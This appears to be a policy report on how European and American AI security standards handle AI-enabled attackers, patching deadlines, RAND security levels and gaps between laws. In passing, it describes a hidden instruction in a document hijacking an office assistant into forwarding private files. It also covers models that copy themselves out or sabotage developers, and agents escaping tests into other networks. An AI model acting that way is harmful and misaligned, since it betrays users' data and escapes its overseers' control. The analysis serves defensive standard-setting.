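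The first three requirements work against either attacker only if the company carries them out without mistakes. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 accounts and one of them, left over from an old project, still has access to everything. A human intruder might try a few dozen accounts and give up, but an AI attacker can try them all. The locked-door argument, which is right about a single door, is therefore less convincing for a building with 2,000 of them. The text of the requirement can stay the same, but the hospital has less room for error, and an assessor who checks a sample of 50 accounts would very probably miss the one with full access.

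Response times are the clearest case for changing the numbers in a standard. A rule that staff must act within 24 hours of an alarm might have been enough against an intruder who needed a week. In AISI's test, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished more than eight hours before that deadline, even if the alarm had gone off at the start. Under a four-hour rule, staff would have had to act before even the fastest run finished, provided an alarm went off within the first hour or so. Most small companies have nobody on duty at night, so they could meet a short deadline only by isolating systems automatically.

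Query limits need fairly little change for AI attackers, because they were always meant to stop programs rather than people typing questions by hand. If copying a model takes a million questions and each account may ask 1,000 a day, the job takes 1,000 days with one account or ten days with 100. AI may make it easier to open and run the 100 accounts, or to choose better questions so that fewer are needed. A lower limit helps against both, but it also annoys paying customers, and checking who opens accounts may be more effective.

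This dispute hardly affects EN 304 223, because the standard contains few such numbers. It requires developers to provide security updates where possible but sets no deadline, and it mentions limits on queries but doesn't specify how many to allow. A company can therefore comply using deadlines and limits chosen for human attackers. An overlay could fill in the values that NIST's catalogue leaves blank with AI attackers in mind, without changing the controls.

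### A patching deadline worked through

Suppose a supplier publishes a patch for the software on the hospital's server. The hospital has 14 days to install it, the limit the British certification scheme Cyber Essentials sets for serious flaws. Attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, so the hospital is at risk from when someone can exploit the flaw until the patch is installed. If the hospital takes all 14 days, it is exposed for four days to a human attacker who needs ten days to prepare, and for 13.5 days to an AI attacker that needs half a day.

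When attacks cost less, somebody is also more likely to try on any given day. For illustration, we can assume that the chance of a break-in on each day at risk is 1% with human attackers and 10% with AI attackers. If the daily chance is *p*, the chance of at least one break-in over *d* days at risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

| Deadline | Human attackers: days at risk | Chance of a break-in | AI attackers: days at risk | Chance of a break-in |
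|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 | 4% | 13.5 | 76% |
| 7 days | 0 | 0% | 6.5 | 50% |
| 1 day | 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 6 hours | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A hospital that had accepted a 4% risk would now have to patch within about a day to stay near that level. Only the deadline in the requirement changes, but leaving it at 14 days would make the requirement close to useless.

The low cost of attacks raises the risk more here than their speed does. If AI shortened preparation to half a day but the daily chance stayed at 1%, the risk under the 14-day deadline would rise from 4% to 13%. If AI instead raised the daily chance to 10% but preparation still took ten days, the risk would rise to 34%.

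The human column probably allows too much time. The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, so a two-week deadline was too long even before the newest models. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He adds that the necessary standards and tools already exist and that only the urgency is new. Advocates of the locked-door view would agree with him, though going from two weeks to a few hours is a large change for the staff who do the work.

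Short deadlines can also leave too little time for testing. A patch can break the software it repairs, so a hospital wants to test an update before installing it on a machine that helps doctors find tumours. If the tests take two days, a hospital with a one-day deadline must skip them or break the rule. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that the NCSC expects organisations to accept trade-offs between faster updates and disruption. Drafters could instead require a company to install the patch within a day or take the server off the internet until it has. That would work better for a server that only internal staff use than for one that patients depend on.

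A patching deadline doesn't help against a flaw that has no patch. If AI attackers find many such flaws before suppliers do, a standard has to rely more on least privilege and isolation, which don't depend on patching quickly.

### Setting the scope by the attacker's strength

A standard could avoid choosing between human and AI attackers by stating how strong an attacker a system should withstand. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND on preventing theft of the learned numbers that make up a model. They divided attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably stop attackers of that class.

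| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person with several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | One capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state organisations in their standard operations | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million |
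| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion |

The classes also differ in the infrastructure and access to the target that attackers start with. Amateurs have neither, while the strongest states have built up both over decades. Nevo and colleagues recommended measures for each security level, from ordinary good practice at SL1 to measures at SL5 that companies couldn't yet put in place.

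AI developers have adopted the idea in different ways. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend security in line with a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might reach, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic instead listed kinds of attacker. ASL-3, the security standard it put into effect with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, covered criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or attacks by states that target the company specifically.

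The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also bases its security requirements on the attacker. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security commitments apply to the most capable models. A developer that signs must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures are meant to protect against. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. In setting the goal, the developer must consider its models' current and likely future capabilities.

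A March 2025 draft required at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final text sets no minimum level, which gives developers more freedom to adapt but makes them harder to compare. For example, one company could include states among the attackers it expects while another leaves them out.

The code is unusually explicit that AI can be an insider threat. It requires developers to protect against models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. Its measures against insiders include background checks on staff and sandboxes around models, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Background checks are useless against a model, so AI insiders do require different measures from human ones. Sandboxing isn't wholly new, though, since companies have long isolated programs they don't trust.

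Defining scope by attackers' strength settles some practical questions. A company can aim for SL1 or SL2 and leave foreign intelligence services out of scope while still acknowledging that they exist. An assessor can hire testers with roughly the skills and budget of the chosen class of attacker, which is a clearer test than whether a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". But the levels concern the theft of models, so they barely cover poisoned training data and don't cover what a company owes an outsider whose server its agent has damaged.

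### Which class an AI attacker belongs to

RAND describes its classes in people, time and money, and AI changes how much an attacker can do with each. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, so an amateur with $1,000 could pay for five such runs, and an opportunist with $10,000 could pay for 59. Judged by spending alone, the attacker would be an amateur, and SL1 would be enough. Yet the amateur's money would have bought control of a network with better protection than many companies have. (The price is also too low as an estimate for criminals, who can't simply buy the model with its safeguards switched off and would still have to get into the network first.)

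It makes more sense to compare results by asking what kind of human team could have achieved them. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so that attack is within reach of RAND's amateur, who has several days. Classifying the attack on Zero Energy in the same way would require an estimate of how long skilled people would need to attack that network. Such estimates are expensive, and AISI has few timed results from people even for its longer individual tasks.

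An AI attacker's abilities are also uneven. A state's intelligence service can bribe an engineer or send somebody into the building, and SL4 and SL5 require some protection against both. A model may equal a team of experts at finding flaws in software but be unable to do either without human help. If a drafter put it in the fourth class for its software skills, companies would pay for guards and building work that do nothing against it. Putting it in the second class might leave their software with too little protection. A separate rating for software attacks would fit better, but RAND's single scale doesn't have one.

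GTG-1002 raises the opposite problem. The group's state sponsorship suggests the fourth class, but the group relied on common tools, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins among about 30 targets. An attacker's identity and the strength of a particular operation can therefore point to different levels.

Any placement would also need frequent revision, because the models anyone can download are getting closer to the best ones. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cites AISI's finding that they are 4 to 6 months behind, and expects downloadable models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. AISI found that the gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and intelligence agency, has warned that it is "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors are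 many months behind. An ability that only a developer's own testers have in December could therefore be available to an amateur by the following summer. A standard could name only the class of attacker and leave a body such as AISI to publish, every few months, what that class can do with the AI systems available to it.

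## One wide standard or several narrow ones

A company worried about both model theft and agents that act without instruction needs RAND's security levels and the US practices of October 2026. Standards bodies could instead write one standard that covers every threat. The EU has split the subject across several laws and standards, so it is a useful test of how well they fit together.

### One document for every threat

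With one wide standard, a company has only one standard to check. A ten-person company with a chatbot probably has no lawyer to compare the scope clauses of several. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, gives some idea of how firms cope with narrow standards. ETSI has drafted 17 standards to support it, for products such as password managers, smart home assistants and connected toys. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) reports that many small and medium-sized firms know about the law but don't know which standard covers their product, which tools test against it or which funding programmes pay for the work.

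A wide standard also suits attacks that mix methods, such as using a stolen password to poison training data, because an analyst can follow the whole attack in one document, from the login to the retrained model. With two separate standards, both could omit the server because each was written on the assumption that the other covered it.

A wide standard covers each threat in less depth. EN 304 223 is 16 pages long and has to suit almost every AI system, so many of its provisions are a single sentence. If the committee added detailed provisions on AI attackers and uninstructed actions, the company with the chatbot would have to read pages it doesn't need. The committee would also have to agree on everything at once, so a disagreement about agents could delay an uncontroversial provision on backups.

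### Several documents with a part each

A narrow document can be specific enough to check. EN 304 223 requires developers to have dedicated environments for development, with "technical controls to ensure separation", but an assessor could argue for a long time about what counts as "separation". The October practices cover little else, so they can be more specific. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies recommend that an agent reach only addresses on a strict list, which an assessor can read, and only through a monitored gateway. They also recommend that the developer use infrastructure only once where possible, and suggest placing canaries (decoys that raise an alarm) to catch agents that have gone outside their limits. According to the National Law Review, a developer can replay an incident before restarting the agents, to verify that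 the strengthened controls would have caught it.

Specialists can also revise a narrow document without reopening the others. MeriTalk reports that NIST may update SP 800-92, its guidance on log management, to cover evidence from AI systems, alongside its plans for SP 800-61. An engineer who knows what a model's logs should record can work on that update without waiting for others to agree on the definition of a malfunction.

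Several narrow standards make more work for the reader. An incident team might need three or four of them open while an attack is still under way. More seriously, every narrow standard leaves something out, and usually no committee is responsible for checking that another standard includes it.

### How EU law divides the work

Article 15(5) of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use for recruitment or that manufacturers build into medical devices. It requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists attacks specific to AI:

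- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Where appropriate, the system needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the listed threats. The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The general requirement is wider than the list, since it also covers an outsider who uses a stolen password to alter a system's outputs.

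The Cyber Resilience Act covers the conventional security of most hardware and software sold in the EU and takes full effect in December 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports that several of ETSI's draft standards for the Act require modern cryptography, secure default settings, updates after the sale and a machine-readable list of software components. The Act generally doesn't cover services that customers reach only through a website.

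Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act links it to the AI Act. Suppose a company sells recruitment software that employers install on their own computers. The software is both a digital product and a high-risk AI system. It counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the software and the company's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the company's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The company can therefore do one security assessment for both laws, but the assessment has to cover attacks on machine learning, because protection against them is part of what the company must demonstrate.

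The link doesn't help every developer. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical devices regulation, so the maker of the hospital's tumour model has to look for its conventional security requirements in that regulation, a third law. A talking toy may come under the Cyber Resilience Act without being a high-risk AI system. Its maker then has to assess the product's security risks in general, but Article 15(5) and its list of attacks don't apply.

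The EU has also postponed its rules on high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that became applicable on 27 July 2026 and gave standards bodies more time to finish the necessary standards. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in service on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment model that an employer installs in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns could therefore be exempt from Article 15(5) for years.

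### The standard being written for Article 15(5)

CEN and CENELEC, which with ETSI make up the EU's three official standards bodies, are writing the standard meant to support Article 15(5). They published the draft, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), in May 2026. Its scope clause repeats the Article's list of attacks almost word for word. For each kind of attack, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Other clauses cover testing, including what testers should assume an attacker knows and what result is acceptable. The draft is more than three times as long as EN 304 223, although it covers fewer threats.

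CEN-CENELEC's draft standard takes the specialised view further than the law does. It "focuses exclusively on AI-specific cybersecurity aspects" and leaves conventional requirements to other standards. A provider could therefore follow the finished standard completely and still fail to meet the Article's general requirement, for example by leaving a server unpatched. The boundary between AI-specific and conventional cybersecurity is also vague, because the draft defines the latter only as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity". If an attacker uses a stolen password to poison training data, the poisoning is clearly in scope, but the definition doesn't settle which standard covers the stolen password.

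The draft covers prompt injection more clearly than the law does. The Article's list doesn't mention it. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which doesn't fit a paragraph of hidden instructions well, so CEN-CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection separately. They also plan a clause on threats to generative models. They accept that some defences are immature, so if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

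The standard isn't finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the project, dates its start to October 2024. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry in Serbia's catalogue, indicates that the public enquiry ran from 7 May to 6 July 2026, though the dates differ slightly between countries. A formal vote would normally follow. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip that vote if the enquiry goes well, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next version. This gets the standard to companies sooner, but the first edition could still lack a threat that somebody pointed out during the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC don't seem to have published the final text by early December 2026. After publication, the European Commission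 would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal before companies following it gained a presumption of compliance.

### The legal standing of EN 304 223

ETSI's EN 304 223 isn't part of this arrangement. The Estonian catalogue lists no law for it, but lists the AI Act for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on quality management.

The position doesn't seem to have changed since. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) of 2 December, the quality management standard, now EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, so the Commission can't have cited EN 304 223 for that law earlier. EN 18286 gives a presumption of compliance only with Article 17, on quality management, and not with Article 15(5). The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates that first standard to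 18 November 2026. ETSI had adopted EN 304 223 almost a year earlier, so the Commission evidently doesn't count it as a standard supporting that Act.

A company that sells recruitment software and meets every "shall" in EN 304 223 therefore has no presumption of compliance with either law and must make the case itself. Its work on EN 304 223 can still help. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, a provider that hasn't used harmonised standards must describe its own solutions and list any other standards it applied. The threat analysis, test records and audit trail required by EN 304 223 would supply much of that description. Cadzow reported in 2025 that the earlier version of the text "maps to most of the requirements" in the Act, but a mapping shows only that two documents deal with the same subject. A company that ignored data poisoning in its threat modelling could conform to EN 304 223 and still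 break the law, because the standard only recommends addressing it there, whereas Article 15(5) of the Act requires measures against it where appropriate.

A standard's legal standing matters less for a system that isn't high-risk. A hospital or a bank can also write EN 304 223 into a contract with its supplier, who then has to follow the standard whether or not the Commission cites it.

### Four cases read against four texts

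Suppose four security incidents occur. An employee at an AI developer copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to a private drive. At another company, an instruction hidden in a document takes over an AI office assistant, which forwards private files to a stranger. A criminal directs an AI agent to break into an AI system and alter its outputs. A developer's AI agent escapes from a test and enters another company's network.

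The table compares how EN 304 223, Article 15(5), NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile and the October practices apply to these cases. Only Article 15(5) creates legal duties. The requirements in EN 304 223 bind only companies that have adopted it or agreed by contract to follow it.

| Case | Text | Covered? | Relevant words | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee copies weights | EN 304 223 | Yes | Protection for confidential "model weights" (5.2.1-4.2) | Developer |
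| Employee copies weights | Article 15(5) | Doubtful | "confidentiality attacks" | Provider, if the system is high-risk |
| Employee copies weights | Cyber AI Profile | Yes | "Securing AI System Components" | Nobody; advice for the developer |
| Employee copies weights | US practices | No | "uninstructed actions" by an agent; here a person acted | Nobody |
| Hidden instruction | EN 304 223 | Yes | "withstand adversarial AI attacks" (5.1.2-2) | Developer and system operator |
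| Hidden instruction | Article 15(5) | Only if high-risk | Inputs that cause the model to "make a mistake" | Provider |
| Hidden instruction | Cyber AI Profile | Yes | "Securing AI System Components" | Nobody; advice for the company |
| Hidden instruction | US practices | No | An "adversarial source" directed the agent | Nobody |
| Criminal's AI agent | EN 304 223 | Yes, like any attacker | "appropriate measures to secure APIs, models, data" (5.2.2-1) | Developer and system operator |
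| Criminal's AI agent | Article 15(5) | Only if high-risk | Attempts by "third parties" | Provider |
| Criminal's AI agent | Cyber AI Profile | Yes, in two focus areas | "Securing AI System Components"; "Thwarting AI-enabled Cyber Attacks" | Nobody; advice for the target |
| Criminal's AI agent | US practices | No | An "adversarial source" directed the agent | Nobody |
| Agent escapes from a test | EN 304 223 | Partly | "technical controls to ensure separation" (5.2.2-3) | Developer |
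| Agent escapes from a test | Article 15(5) | No | Resistance to "third parties", not protection for them | Nobody |
| Agent escapes from a test | Cyber AI Profile | Victim's side only | "Thwarting AI-enabled Cyber Attacks" | Nobody; advice for the victim |
| Agent escapes from a test | US practices | Yes | "significant uninstructed actions" | Nobody; advice for the developer |

Some of these answers come almost directly from the texts. EN 304 223 mentions model weights, and the American agencies' definition covers prompt injection and agents that act on their own. The others are interpretations of general wording, and those for Megas and colleagues' draft profile depend on the titles of its focus areas. A regulator or court could disagree, especially on Article 15(5), whose rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

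### Gaps and overlaps

Article 15(5) is a poor fit for the employee who copies the weights. Its general requirement concerns outsiders who alter a system, but the employee is an insider who changes nothing. The Article's list of attacks includes confidentiality attacks, and CEN-CENELEC's definition of these mentions the extraction of information about model parameters. However, according to a note to the definition, such attacks exploit a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, whereas the employee copied a file. This gap may be deliberate, because the AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights more than a developer's property. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models are separately expected to protect against insiders. For the maker of an ordinary recruitment model, the only equivalent is the voluntary provisions in EN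 304 223.

The October practices might stop this employee by accident. The agencies advise developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights. Closing such a channel may also block employees, even though theft by an employee isn't a control incident.

Whether the law covers the hijacked assistant depends on the assistant's job. One that drafts letters usually isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants is, even though the same hidden instruction works on both. Article 15(5) requires the provider to make the assistant resistant to such attacks, but the employer often decides which mailboxes and folders it can open. EN 304 223 handles this better because provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions, applies to the system operator as well as the developer.

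Three of the four texts apply to the criminal's AI agent if its target is high-risk. The overlap helps if one document has a weak provision, but the company has to keep records for each document using different terms. The employer that uses the recruitment model is a "system operator" in EN 304 223 and a "deployer" in the AI Act. The AI Act also uses the word "operator", but its definition includes importers and distributors. In the October practices, the "operator" is whoever runs the agent, often its developer. A company that assigned tasks using one document's role names could easily give them to the wrong people under another.

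The overlap also disappears if the agent uses a conventional method, such as breaking in through an unpatched server. Article 15(5) still applies in principle, but the draft standard for it doesn't deal with patches. If the flaw is in a product on the market, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to deal with it, but doesn't require the hospital to install the patch. EN 304 223 requires system operators to deliver security updates to end-users.

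The largest gap in Europe's rules concerns agents that escape from a test. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to tests before a system reaches the market. It makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions, but a developer would argue that it never meant to test its agent on a stranger's network. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to limit the harm their products do to the availability of other people's services, but it applies to products on the market, and an agent still under test isn't one. In EN 304 223, ETSI justifies the separate development environment by the need to keep non-public training data inside it. A developer could satisfy that purpose and still leave the agent a way onto the internet. The provision also refers to "development and model tuning" but doesn't mention evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation when its agents entered Hugging Face.

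The sandboxes in the code of practice for general-purpose AI come closer to covering this case, but only developers who sign the code have to use them. The American practices cover it best, but they are voluntary.

Drafters of narrow standards could find gaps like this one early if they named the document that covers each threat they exclude. The introduction to prEN 18282 refers readers to "applicable ICT cybersecurity standards" for conventional threats. That is adequate for passwords, which many standards cover. If CEN-CENELEC had tried to name a European standard for agents that attack third parties, they would have struggled to find one.
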